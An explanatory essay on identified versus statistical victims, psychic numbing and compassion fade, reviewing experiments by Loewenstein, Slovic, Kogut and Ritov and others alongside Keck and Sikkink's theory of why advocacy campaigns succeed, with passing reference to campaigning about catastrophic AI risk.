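# Identified victims, psychic numbing and the success of advocacy campaigns

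## What identified and statistical victims are

In *The life you save may be your own*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1968) contrasted the public's responses to two kinds of preventable death. He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers would flood the post office with small change for her. He then imagined that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals deteriorate and preventable deaths rise slightly. Few people would weep or donate money, and nobody could attribute any particular death to the missing tax.

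The girl is an identified victim, a particular person whom others already know to be hurt or in danger, even if they don't have her name or photograph. The patients are statistical victims because some number of people will come to harm, but nobody can say which ones. The identifiable victim effect is a greater willingness to help an identified victim than statistical victims with the same need.

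The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink hold that international campaigns succeed more often when they can show bodily harm to vulnerable people. The psychology of identified victims could explain this if identified victims raise sympathy, sympathy becomes political pressure, and pressure changes rules. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. Showing such harm is difficult for people who campaign about catastrophic AI risk (the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), since the harms they fear most have no victims yet.

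Schelling had the narrower aim of giving governments a sensible way to price safety. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the problem to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1950 its analysts recommended attacking the Soviet Union with swarms of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. They had given no weight to the crews' lives, and the Air Force was furious. Schelling's solution was to price small risks instead of the life of a known person. In Banzhaf's example, cleaner air in a city of one million people cuts each resident's chance of an early death by one in 500,000. The policy should save two lives (1,000,000 ÷ 500,000), but each resident gains only 0.0002 percentage points of safety. No one is paying to rescue a particular person, but if each resident would pay, say, $10 for the added safety,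 an economist divides $10 by 1/500,000 to get $5 million, the "value of a statistical life".

Identified and statistical victims differ in several ways at once, which makes the effect hard to explain. The stock example is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 from the public. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, listed four things that could lie behind such generosity:

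- **Vividness.** The public sees the victim's face and hears from the parents.
- **Certainty.** An identified victim will die without help, whereas a statistical death is only probable.
- **Share of the group at risk.** If 120 people die in a plane crash, they are a minute fraction of everyone who flies and the whole of those on board.
- **Timing.** People decide about an identified victim after the accident, when blame comes into it, and about statistical victims beforehand.

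Jenni and Loewenstein had people rate, from one to five, how important it was for government to remove various risks. The share of the group that was at risk made a clear difference to the ratings, while vividness, certainty and timing made little difference.

That left Schelling's intuition about the girl without much support, but Loewenstein was among those who doubted that the result settled the question. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested the effect of identification without any personal details. Each player in their laboratory game received $10 in tokens, and half the players, chosen by lot, lost theirs. Each player who kept the money could share it with one loser, known only by a number. Some players drew the number just before deciding how much to give, and the rest drew it just afterwards. They gave an average of $3.42 when the loser had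 already been drawn and $2.12 when the loser had not.

Small and Loewenstein then paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in a survey. Each person read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, with short descriptions of four families. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the house; in the other it had not yet chosen. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not.

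These experiments provide modest evidence. The field result barely reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance. In the laboratory, everyone in a session got the same version, so the 76 decisions were less independent than they look. The experiments are still the clearest illustration of the concept, because the donors knew no more about the identified victim than about the statistical one.

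### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose a charity tests four appeals for children with the same illness, showing each to different donors. The first is for Lena, aged seven, and includes her photograph. The second is for eight children, all named and pictured. The third is for one child the donor is told nothing about, and the fourth is for a million children.

| Appeals compared | What differs | What the comparison tests |
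|---|---|---|
| Lena and one unnamed child | Personal details, and perhaps whether the charity has chosen the child yet | Identification |
| Lena and eight named children | Number | Singularity effect |
| One unnamed child and a million children | Number, over a huge range | Compassion fade or scope insensitivity |
| Lena and a million children | Personal details and number together | No single effect |

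*Identification* is about who the victim is. Unless the charity takes care, even the comparison in the first row can mix identification with description. If the unnamed child is already a patient, both children are identified victims and only the description differs. If the charity has yet to pick a child, the donor is comparing an identified victim with a statistical one. Small and Loewenstein's design in effect compares two unnamed children, one already picked and one not.

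The *singularity effect* is people's greater willingness to help one victim than a group with the same need. All nine children in the second row have names and faces, so identification cannot explain a difference in how people respond to the appeals.

*Compassion fade* is a fall in compassion or helping as the number of victims rises, and *scope insensitivity* means valuing a benefit or a harm almost the same whatever its size. The two predict different donations, though writers often treat them as one thing. Suppose the average donor gives $5 for one unnamed child. An average of $3 for a million children would show compassion fade, while an average of $5 or $6 would show only scope insensitivity. The singularity effect may be the first step of a longer fade, or it may be specific to the number one, with no further fall between eight victims and a million. Researchers can tell which only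 by comparing appeals for several different numbers of victims.

Much public discussion relies on the comparison between Lena and a million children, which is roughly the one Schelling made. It is the most striking of the four comparisons but the least informative, because if people give more to Lena, the reason could be her photograph, her being alone, or both. It is also uncertain whether any of these effects is dependable, since some large recent replications have failed to find them.

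### Psychic numbing, from Hiroshima to the charity appeal

Writers on compassion fade often use the phrase "psychic numbing", which originally had another meaning. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton was in Japan to study young people when he visited Hiroshima in April 1962. *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"* (Zwigenberg, 2023) describes his astonishment that nobody had made a comprehensive psychological study of the bombing in seventeen years. Researchers had questioned survivors since 1945, but mostly with other aims, such as preparing Americans for a nuclear attack or furthering the cause of peace. Lifton did the study himself and wrote *Death in Life*, a book about the *hibakusha*, the people who had lived through the bomb, as he recalled in an essay for the Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2009).

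Lifton told Michigan Public (2023) that people who go through very great trauma either close down or open out. He called the closing down psychic numbing, "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel", which could be protective. He noticed something like it in himself. The first interviews left him shocked and exhausted, but within days the same horrors affected him less. He later extended the term to people who had not been bombed. In an interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* page, he said the public understood that hydrogen bombs could end the world, then suppressed that knowledge through numbing.

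The psychologist Paul Slovic moved the phrase "psychic numbing" further from its original meaning. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he uses it for the failure of feeling to grow with the number of victims, which he thinks helps to explain why governments and publics ignore genocide. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Psychic Numbing* page, which presents this research, the felt value of protecting life rises most between no lives and one, and further lives add less.

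Slovic distinguishes his use of "numbing" from Lifton's. He writes that Lifton's kind helped rescue workers function after the bomb, while his own leads to apathy. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2013) repeats the contrast. "Rescue workers" is a slip, since Lifton's book was about survivors, and it hides how different the two ideas are. Lifton interviewed people who had been in the middle of mass death. Slovic describes spectators, and his evidence comes largely from experiments on how people value lives and how much they give. Lifton's interviews can't show that a donor feels less for eight children than for Lena.

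### Victims without a face

"A million children" in the charity's last appeal could describe three different groups, and a campaigner can do different things for each.

Statistical victims may be people who are already ill but have not been counted. Slovic reports that in 2005, estimates of the death toll in Darfur, in western Sudan, ranged from 60,000 to 400,000. Each of the dead was a particular person whom somebody had known. They were anonymous only to the distant public, and a reporter who travelled to Darfur could identify some of them for that public.

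They may instead be healthy children, some of whom will fall ill. A campaigner can photograph a child at risk, but that child will probably come to no harm, as with nearly all the residents of Banzhaf's city. The victims do not always become identifiable later, either. A crash turns statistical victims into identified ones overnight, whereas a decaying hospital system or dirty air raises the number of deaths without showing which deaths it caused.

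The million may also be children not yet born. No reporter can find them, and the decision under debate may affect which children are born. A campaigner can only offer a substitute, such as an imagined descendant or a living child who represents later ones. The victims of an AI catastrophe would include both people alive now and people not yet born.

### What researchers measure

A study of Lena's appeal could measure any of six outcomes: how sad or concerned people feel; how much they say they would give (hypothetical donation); how much they actually give (real donation); whether they want the state to pay for such treatment (policy support); whether they sign petitions, march, lobby or vote over the issue (political action); and whether a legislature or government changes the rules (law).

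Studies in this area often report two statistics. A correlation, r, measures how closely the relationship between two quantities fits a straight line. It ranges from −1 (a perfect line, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect line, with both rising together). A standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

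Calculated from Small and Loewenstein's figures, the effect size d is about 0.59 in the laboratory game and 0.26 for the Habitat letter. Both studies measured real money, but the effect was less than half as large outside the laboratory.

People's feelings may only partly predict how much they give. Slovic describes an experiment in which Swedish students could donate to a seven-year-old girl called Rokia, to a boy called Moussa, or to both together. Feelings and donations correlated at r = .52 for either child alone and at r = .19 for the pair. Squaring r shows that feelings were linearly associated with about 27% of the variation in donations for a single child and 4% for the pair. The students were rating how they felt about donating, so a generous gift may have produced a warm feeling as easily as the reverse.

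Donations are also a poor guide to policy support because a donor can reasonably give the same amount whether an appeal mentions one child or a million. If $5 buys the same amount of medicine in both cases, the gift does equal good. But a citizen who thinks a programme for a million children deserves no more public money than a programme for one is making a very large mistake. Policy ratings have a different weakness, which is that raters don't have to act on them. Slovic reports that students gave stronger support to airport equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives than to equipment that would save 150 lives, but none of them had to buy the equipment or vote for anyone who would.

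The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948, when the Holocaust was fresh in memory. The United States took forty years to ratify it and did so in a weakened form. Senator William Proxmire made 3,211 speeches for ratification over nineteen years. According to Slovic, ratification succeeded only when President Reagan needed to atone for an embarrassing visit to a German cemetery where SS officials are buried. When Saddam Hussein's government then set out to destroy Iraq's rural Kurds, the Reagan administration sided with him.

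Slovic and colleagues conclude that the law should prompt action when people's feelings do not. They suggest, for instance, that ten deaths might automatically trigger a United Nations investigation, and that a hundred might give the investigators wider powers. They assume that officials deciding on intervention go numb in the same way as students giving away a few dollars, but the donation experiments did not test this.

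## The view that campaigns succeed by showing injured people

Keck and Sikkink set out their claim in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), a book about transnational advocacy networks, which are loose alliances of campaigners in several countries who share information and put pressure on governments, companies and bodies such as the World Bank. They looked for the issues around which these networks had organised most effectively, and found two kinds most often. The first is bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, especially when a short and clear causal chain connects the harm to someone responsible. The second is the denial of legal equality of opportunity.

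Campaigners have a clearer target to pressure when the causal chain is short. Activists persuaded people that the World Bank was responsible for the harm its projects did to local people and their surroundings. They had less success in blaming the International Monetary Fund for hunger and food riots. The Fund lends money on conditions, a government meets them by cutting subsidies, the price of bread rises and the poor go hungry. Campaigners then have at least two institutions to blame, and each can blame the other.

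Campaigns against legal inequality target a law. Apartheid laws denied most South Africans basic rights, so campaigners could name the statutes they wanted repealed. Keck and Sikkink observe that severe racial inequality in Brazil, where no law required it, never caused the same concern abroad. Sympathy for injured people can't explain the half of their claim about legal inequality, because a campaign against an unequal law doesn't need an injured person.

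Their best example of the power of campaigning against bodily harm comes from women's movements. In the 1970s, women's groups in rich countries campaigned mostly against discrimination, while many groups in poorer countries cared more about development and economic justice, and the two sides often quarrelled. Activists later began to treat wife-beating in the United States and Europe, dowry deaths in India, female genital cutting in Africa and the rape of political prisoners in Latin America as a single issue, violence against women. Women who disagreed about economics could agree to oppose these abuses, and in 1993 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration against such violence.

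In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books on advocacy campaigns, Price (2003) quotes Keck and Sikkink's reason for expecting campaigns to succeed by showing injured people. They write that bodily harm and legal equality touch on beliefs and experiences that "transcend a specific cultural or political context". Their reasoning rests on a conjecture that people everywhere share an instinctive revulsion at injury to the helpless. Keck and Sikkink don't test the conjecture, and a set of historical cases could hardly have tested it. Sikkink later returned to the subject in *International Norms, Moral Psychology and Neuroscience*, a book written with Price and listed on Harvard University's *Kathryn Sikkink* page.

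The historical pattern also has weaknesses. Even if nine out of ten successful campaigns concerned bodily harm, that would mean little if the same proportion of failed campaigns did too, and critics have often complained that scholars in this field neglect the failures. Price doesn't find the complaint damning, and credits Keck and Sikkink in particular with studying failed campaigns. But he admits that nobody can generalise about campaign tactics without systematically comparing successes and failures.

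Some campaigns have also done well without an injured person to show. Price is most impressed by Matthew Evangelista's history of scientists whose expertise gave them influence when they pressed Soviet leaders to limit nuclear testing and missile defence. Another of the books describes how Transparency International made headway against corruption by building coalitions with insiders. Neither case refutes Keck and Sikkink, who claim only that certain issues appear most often among the successes. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito call their framework "a foundational reference point" in the introduction to a later collection on transnational advocacy.

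### Twenty-five lives out of twenty-five

Experiments on identified victims might provide evidence of the instinct that Keck and Sikkink assume. A campaigner would want to know what triggers it, since each of the four explanations that Jenni and Loewenstein tested would call for a different appeal. If vividness matters, she should describe the victim in detail. If certainty matters, she should stress that the victim will die without help. If timing matters, she may have to wait until the harm has happened. If people respond to the proportion of a group that can be saved, she should define the group narrowly.

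Only the last of these did well. In the first of two experiments, 86 people rated how important it was to remove various dangers, with the scenarios for each explanation scattered among other questions. One road-safety programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a particular highway interchange, and another would save 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on American roads. Forty-four people rated the interchange programme higher, 13 rated the national programme higher and 29 rated the two equally. Another 41 people compared the programmes side by side, where they could see that the number of lives saved was the same. Twenty-one of them chose the interchange programme and only three chose the national one. People therefore seem to stand by this preference when they notice it.

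Surprisingly, vivid details about a victim did not reliably increase people's concern in two experiments by Jenni and Loewenstein. In the first, they described one victim of a road accident as a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents, and another simply as a person. Eight people rated the secretary's rescue as more important, 13 the anonymous person's, and 64 rated them the same. In case something about the secretary had put people off, they wrote news stories for the second experiment about eight different people trapped in a garage after an earthquake. They asked 121 adults at Pittsburgh's airport how much they cared about the victim, and whether they would close a busy freeway to make the rescue slightly safer. Neither a description nor a photograph made a reliable difference, and the readers who saw a photograph said they cared slightly less.

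The results for certainty were mixed. Twenty-six people thought it more important to prevent ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt than to prevent a death toll that would probably be about ten, and six thought the reverse. The preference disappeared when people compared the two cases directly, and it did not appear in the airport experiment.

On timing, the first experiment found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Twice as many people gave priority to finding a camper before she was exposed to a pesticide as to finding someone already poisoned. This result may not apply to campaigns about future harm in general, because the camper was a particular person in known danger, which makes her an identified victim.

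Even the successful explanation has problems. Jenni and Loewenstein concede that a programme that ends all deaths at one interchange may sound more believable, or better value, than one that saves 25 people somewhere in the United States. In their airport study, they tried to remove this ambiguity by describing one footbridge that would prevent two deaths a year. People gave it higher priority when told the two deaths were among four at that intersection than among 1,700 across Pennsylvania, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

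The size of the group also depends largely on how someone describes it. A disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of everybody. A campaigner can truthfully report the same deaths as half a village or as a tiny fraction of a country. Jenni and Loewenstein doubted that public policy should depend on which description she chooses, except perhaps where the group is a real community.

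### A loser already drawn

Small and Loewenstein tested whether identification affects giving when the group stays the same. In their lottery game, players gave about 60% more when they had drawn the loser's number before deciding. The same number of people had lost their money in either case, so Small and Loewenstein concluded that the losers' share of the group couldn't fully explain the difference. A defender of that explanation could answer that drawing the number first turns the loser from one of several people into a group of one. The experiment can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

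For a campaigner, knowing how many people gave and how much each gave is more useful than knowing the averages. In the game, almost as many players gave something to an undrawn loser as to a drawn one, but they gave less. Only 19% gave at least half their money when the draw was still to come, against 46% when the loser had already been drawn. With the Habitat for Humanity letter, identification also meant that more people gave. About 70% gave something when the charity had already chosen the family, and 57% when it had not. A campaign that needs more supporters would care mainly about the letter result, while the game result would matter more to a charity that relies on a few loyal donors.

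Small and Loewenstein suspected that sympathy explained these results, so they showed the Habitat letters to another 42 students and asked how sympathetic they felt, how responsible they felt, and whether they had imagined being in the family's place. The answers did not differ reliably between the two letters. This is weak evidence against sympathy, since the sample was small and the students had no money at stake. But it leaves the link between identification and feeling in these experiments a guess, as Small and Loewenstein acknowledge. They suggest that a family already chosen may instead give people a clearer reason to act.

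### One child or eight

In *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) varied both the number of victims and the personal details given about them. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or a group of eight, whose lives depended on a new drug. The sum needed was always 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000), and without it none of the children would get the drug. Help would therefore save everybody or nobody, which kept the share of the group saved constant. The students then said how much they would give. The table shows the average amounts in shekels.

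| What students learned about the children | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they were ill | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Students offered reliably more for one child when they saw the child's name and photograph than when they saw no details. A name without a photograph made no reliable difference, and none of the details reliably changed the sums offered for eight children. With names and photographs, students offered about twice as much for one child as for eight. Without them, they offered about the same for one as for eight, which shows scope insensitivity but not a singularity effect.

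Every child in these stories was already a patient, and so an identified victim. The experiment tested what happens when people learn more about such a victim. Its results conflict with those of the airport experiment, in which photographs had no effect. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. A toddler with a fatal illness may move people more than an adult in a collapsed garage, and the students were asked to name a sum for charity, while the travellers were asked whether to close a freeway.

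The averages are also unreliable because each version had only about 31 readers. Telling readers a single child's age apparently cut the average offer from 47 shekels to 26. No theory explains this drop, and it is probably due to chance, but it is more than half as large as the rise from 47 shekels to 84 when students were given the child's age, name and photograph. A much larger attempt to replicate part of this work later failed.

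In Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, with 112 students, those who read about a single child with a name and photograph reported more distress than anyone else. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports that this distress explained part of the difference in giving. Kogut and Ritov's third experiment, with real contributions, supported their main finding.

### What happens when donors think

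Small, Loewenstein and Slovic asked whether people who think harder about their donations treat victims more equally. They paid people around a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter from Save the Children and an envelope for any money they wished to donate.

In one experiment, 159 people each received one of three letters asking for a donation. The first showed Rokia, the girl from Slovic's Swedish experiment, and promised that any donation would go to her. People who read it gave an average of $2.38. The second gave only statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi, and its readers gave an average of $1.14. The third contained both Rokia and the statistics. The added facts were true and relevant, and the money would still go to Rokia, but the average gift was $1.43, 40% less than for the letter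 about her alone.

One explanation is that the statistics made $5 seem too small to matter. To rule this out, Small and colleagues kept the letters the same and changed the reader's state of mind. Before reading the appeal, 165 people either did sums about the speed of moving objects or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". People who read about Rokia gave $1.19 after doing sums and $2.34 after describing their feelings. People who read the statistics gave about $1.50 after either task.

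Telling people about the research had a similar result. Small and colleagues gave half of 121 people a short lesson explaining that the public reacts more strongly to particular victims than to statistics. People who didn't get the lesson gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics, while those who did gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson evened out donations almost entirely by reducing what people gave to Rokia. To check whether people had taken it to mean that donors give "too much" to particular victims, Small and colleagues reworded it to say that people react less strongly to statistics. Donations stayed much the same.

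These are the most quoted results in the field, and they look alarming for campaigners, who usually want the public to see both an individual victim and the scale of the problem. But the results warrant caution because Rokia's letter differed from the statistical one in almost every way at once. It had a name, a photograph, a story, a single beneficiary and a promise about where the money would go. The sums were also small, never exceeding $5.

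Small and colleagues also asked people how upset, touched and sympathetic they were, and whether they felt a moral duty to help. Their average answers were not reliably higher for Rokia than for the statistics. But feelings tracked donations more closely among people who saw Rokia without the lesson, with a correlation of .55, compared with .33 to .39 for everyone else. Perhaps people feel sorry for the hungry in either case but act on the feeling more readily when there is one girl to help. If so, a campaign that shows an injured person may get people to act more on their sympathy while adding little to it.

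Small and colleagues don't conclude that charities should stop featuring individual children like Rokia. Money would do more good if donors spread it according to need, but donors who had no particular child to help might give less in total. Charities already deal with this by showing one child on the poster and spending the money on many. A political campaign can similarly tell one person's story to win a rule that protects thousands.

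### Someone to blame

Keck and Sikkink's causal chain links the injured person to a responsible party, and identifying that party may also affect how people respond. Small and Loewenstein ended their 2003 paper by guessing that identification strengthens whatever people already feel about someone. If it makes people sorrier for a victim, it should also make them angrier with a culprit.

They tested the guess in experiments published in 2005. People punished a wrongdoer more harshly when the wrongdoer had already been determined, and Kogut and Ritov note that this happened even when people learned nothing meaningful about the person. Small and colleagues add that people were angrier with identified wrongdoers and that this anger accounted for the harsher punishment. This is better evidence about the role of emotion than the Habitat letters provided for victims.

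This fits the contrast between the World Bank and the Monetary Fund fairly well. A short chain gives the public an identified wrongdoer to be angry at, while a long one leaves only several parties who each did something. But the Bank is an institution with thousands of staff, and these experiments don't show that people treat an institution as they treat a single cheat. The players could also punish the wrongdoer themselves, whereas an angry citizen usually has to persuade a government to do it.

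People can also direct their anger at the victim. Small and Loewenstein cite earlier psychological work in which people pitied those who suffered through no fault of their own, but felt anger or disgust towards those they held responsible for their troubles. Identifying a victim whom people blame might therefore harm a campaign. The word "vulnerable" is important in Keck and Sikkink's claim because vulnerable people are hard to blame.

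Careful thought may help victims whom people blame. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants decided whether AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. When participants were distracted, both liberals and conservatives favoured patients who seemed blameless. When they could concentrate, only liberals treated both kinds of patient equally. So a campaign for people such as prisoners with violent records might do better with arguments than with portraits.

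### Amnesty's prisoners

Amnesty International organised its work around identified victims decades before psychologists ran these experiments. The British lawyer Peter Benenson launched it in 1961 with a newspaper article, "The Forgotten Prisoners", about people whom governments had locked up for their opinions or beliefs. Amnesty called them prisoners of conscience, and excluded anyone who had used or advocated violence. Each local group adopted particular prisoners. In the early years a group typically had three, one in a Western country, one in a communist country and one in the developing world. Members wrote repeatedly to the ministers, judges and prison governors who had power over the case.

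Nearly everything in the experiments has a parallel here. The group knew who its prisoner was before it acted. It worked for one person's release at a time, so success would mean saving everyone it had set out to save, however many thousands of others were in jail. The rule about violence kept out prisoners whom members might have blamed for their own imprisonment. The causal chain was also very short, since the letters went to the government that could release the prisoner.

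The letters sometimes worked. Prisoners often got better treatment once it was clear that somebody remembered them, according to a passage Price quotes from Ann Marie Clark's history of Amnesty, *Diplomacy of Conscience*. Price calls these "little" victories (the quotation marks are his), and they presumably mattered a lot to the prisoners.

It is less clear that sympathy moved the officials. A prison governor who opened fifty letters from abroad could respond without feeling anything for the prisoner, because he had learned that foreigners were watching and that his government might be embarrassed. Across the books he reviews, Price likewise finds that activists tend to succeed where leaders care about their country's reputation. In Amnesty's model, then, identified victims kept the members writing, but the letters may have worked because officials worried about reputation. The members were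 also unusual people. They gave up evenings for years on behalf of a stranger, a much larger commitment than handing back $2 of a $5 windfall.

Amnesty also had to be accurate. Clark attributes much of its influence to its reputation as a disinterested third party, which it helped to support by adopting prisoners from rival blocs. Price objects that demanding rights for individuals is far from neutral, and he is surely right about governments that deny those rights. But an organisation that gets a prisoner's name or sentence wrong gives any government an easy reply, and a campaign that relies on one person's story is vulnerable if the story turns out to be false.

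Releasing a prisoner does not change the law under which he was jailed, and Amnesty moved on from individual cases to rules. It gave the name "disappearances" to a previously unnamed practice in which governments seized people and then denied holding them. Families could name the missing person but could not show what had happened to him, so he was an identified victim without a visible injury. Amnesty also campaigned for international standards against unlawful killings by governments. According to Clark, the standards followed quickly once the issue was on the agenda, because states had already accepted the underlying human rights principles. She also found that campaigners' access to formal negotiations shrank as the talks reached their crucial stages.

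### From a sympathetic public to a new rule

Identified victims can explain the successes that Keck and Sikkink describe only if they arouse sympathy, that sympathy creates political pressure, and the pressure leads to a new rule or at least a change in how officials apply an old one.

In the experiments on victims and sympathy, each donor reads one letter and hears from nobody else. A campaign has opponents, who can find identified victims too. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of the American "three strikes" laws, which imposed very long sentences on repeat offenders. Supporters told stories of people attacked by repeat offenders, while opponents told stories of fairly harmless offenders who faced life in prison. Sometimes only one side has such stories. In the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, opponents could point to particular workers who would lose their jobs,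 while supporters could only predict that people not yet known would gain jobs. Identified victims can therefore help to defeat a reform whose benefits are statistical.

Sympathy may also fade once the victim is rescued. In 1988 several countries spent millions of dollars to free three grey whales trapped under the Arctic ice. As Jenni and Loewenstein point out, the Japanese whaling industry was spending millions at the same time to find whales and kill them. People who had followed the rescue could feel that the story had ended well. A campaigner has to give them something further to demand, and often has to win over the large organisations that decide which causes get attention. Amnesty's members could turn their concern into pressure by sending a letter to an address they had been given, but most people who are moved by a photograph have no ready way to do this.

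The last link depends heavily on the government under pressure. Price reports Susan Burgerman's list of what human rights campaigners needed to succeed during the civil wars in El Salvador and Guatemala: international norms to appeal to, organised groups inside the country, and members of the elite who both controlled the army and worried about the country's reputation. A great power with strong interests in the country could still block enforcement. Other authors in Price's review note that left-of-centre governments held office across much of the West when campaigners won the treaty banning landmines. People who had lost limbs to mines made that campaign's case easy to grasp, but mines had been injuring people in this way for decades before the treaty.

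Keck and Sikkink could also be right about bodily harm even if the psychology doesn't explain why. Price considers it one of the strongest findings in this literature that new norms succeed more often when activists can graft them on to norms that states already accept. Nearly every state already condemned murder and torture, at least in public, whereas few had accepted any duty to prevent hunger abroad. A campaign against torture could therefore do better than one against hunger because diplomats had less to argue about, even if the public felt no more for one named prisoner than for a thousand anonymous ones.

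## The view that concern does not grow with the number of victims

Slovic starts his 2007 paper on genocide by observing that the worst atrocities don't produce the strongest campaigns, although they should if campaigns worked by making the public feel for victims. In April 1994, some 200,000 people had already died in Rwanda, and the UN Security Council had just cut its peacekeeping force there from 2,500 to 270. The force's commander thought 5,500 reinforcements could have saved tens of thousands of lives. By mid-July, the death toll had reached 800,000.

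American presidents as different as Roosevelt, Clinton and Bush ignored mass murder, and millions of citizens let them. Slovic accepts that every genocide raises its own political and military obstacles, but he suspects a common cause in human psychology. He thinks people help when they feel something for the victims, which happens when they pay attention to the victims and can picture them, and nobody can picture 800,000 people.

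Slovic borrows a distinction between System 1, which is fast, intuitive and emotional, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. System 2 can multiply one death by 800,000. System 1 evolved to protect people and their small groups from dangers they could see. He thinks moral judgements usually come from System 1 first, and that System 2 checks them only loosely.

Slovic's own figures on television news suggest a simpler explanation for some of the neglect. In 2004, the nightly newscasts of ABC, NBC and CBS spent a combined 26 minutes on the genocide in Darfur. A regular viewer would barely have heard of it, so her inaction is weak evidence of how she responds to large numbers. He needs evidence about people who know the numbers, and he looks for it in experiments.

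### What one more life is worth

Slovic graphs different ways of valuing lives, with the number of lives saved (N) on the horizontal axis and the value of saving them (V) on the vertical axis. If every life counts equally, the graph is a straight line, V(N) = N, and saving 10,000 people is worth 10,000 times as much as saving one. He also sees a case for a curve that bends upwards, because a loss big enough to destroy a whole community may be worse than the same number of scattered deaths. People have made similar arguments about human extinction.

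Those curves describe how people might value lives on reflection, but Slovic argues that people actually value them quite differently. One possibility is a concave curve, which keeps rising but gets flatter. A simple formula for it is V(N) = N^a, with a between 0 and 1. If a = 0.5, the value is the square root of the number of lives.

| Lives saved | Total value | Value per life | Value added by one more life |
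|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

If the value of saving lives grows with the square root of their number, saving 10,000 people is worth only ten times as much as saving 100, and each of the 10,000 counts for a hundredth of what one person counts for alone. Slovic's example is that people would hardly feel the difference between saving 87 lives and 88. On this curve, the 88th life adds about 0.05, whereas the first adds 1.

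The exponent *a* is also an elasticity, so when the number of lives rises by 1%, their total value rises by about *a*%. An elasticity of 1 means that total value is proportional to the number of lives, and an elasticity of 0 means complete scope insensitivity.

The formula comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with physical stimuli. In the nineteenth century, E. H. Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change only if it is large relative to what was there before. S. S. Stevens later fitted power functions like this one to loudness, brightness and even the value of money. The figure of 0.5 comes from some studies of brightness, not from estimates of how people value lives. In those studies, a light four times as intense looked only twice as bright.

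*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) gives a closer estimate. It cites experiments on how large the death tolls of wars seem to people, which gave an exponent of 0.32. At that exponent, a war with nine times as many deaths would seem about twice as large (9^0.32 ≈ 2.0). The paper says "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5. When people read the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost a straight line. The curve is therefore unlikely to be a fixed limit on how people perceive death, since changing the units nearly straightened it.

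Slovic thinks that even the concave curve is too optimistic about how the public responds to genocide, because it implies that people respond strongly to the first deaths and never care less as the toll rises. He therefore proposes a collapsing curve, in which feeling is strongest for one victim, begins to fall at two, and collapses at some larger number that he doesn't specify. If this curve is right, a campaigner who reports a higher death toll loses support, whereas under the concave curve she would gain little.

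### The size of the camp

Much of the evidence for a concave curve comes from experiments that hold the number of lives saved constant and vary the number of people in danger. Suppose 4,500 people can be saved and everyone else at risk will die. If how bad a death toll feels grows with its square root, cutting the toll from 11,000 to 6,500 removes about 24 units of badness, while cutting it from 250,000 to 245,500 removes only about 4.5.

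Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this with 54 economics students in 1994, when more than a million Rwandan refugees had fled to Zaire. The students imagined that they were officials in a small developing country, choosing between programmes of similar cost. Two programmes would each supply clean water to save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a jobs programme and a transport programme, but did not compare the two water programmes directly. On a scale from −6 to +6, where a positive score favoured the refugees, the programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp averaged −0.20.

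The researchers then asked the students directly where it was better to save the 4,500. About 44% chose the small camp, 14% chose the large one and 42% had no preference. Two reasonable grounds for choosing the small camp are that handing out scarce water in a vast, desperate crowd might start a riot and that the people saved there might catch cholera again. Only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned reinfection, and several of them thought it a reason to help the large camp.

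In a second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. They rated its benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who wrongly believed the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp.

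A simple preference for saving a large share of the people at risk, which Jenni and Loewenstein found in answers to their road-safety questions, would produce the same results. The students' ratings slightly support the curve, because they judged the plane a little more beneficial when it would leave a camp with nearly all the clean water it needed than when it gave the same help to a camp with almost none. But they were no more willing to send it.

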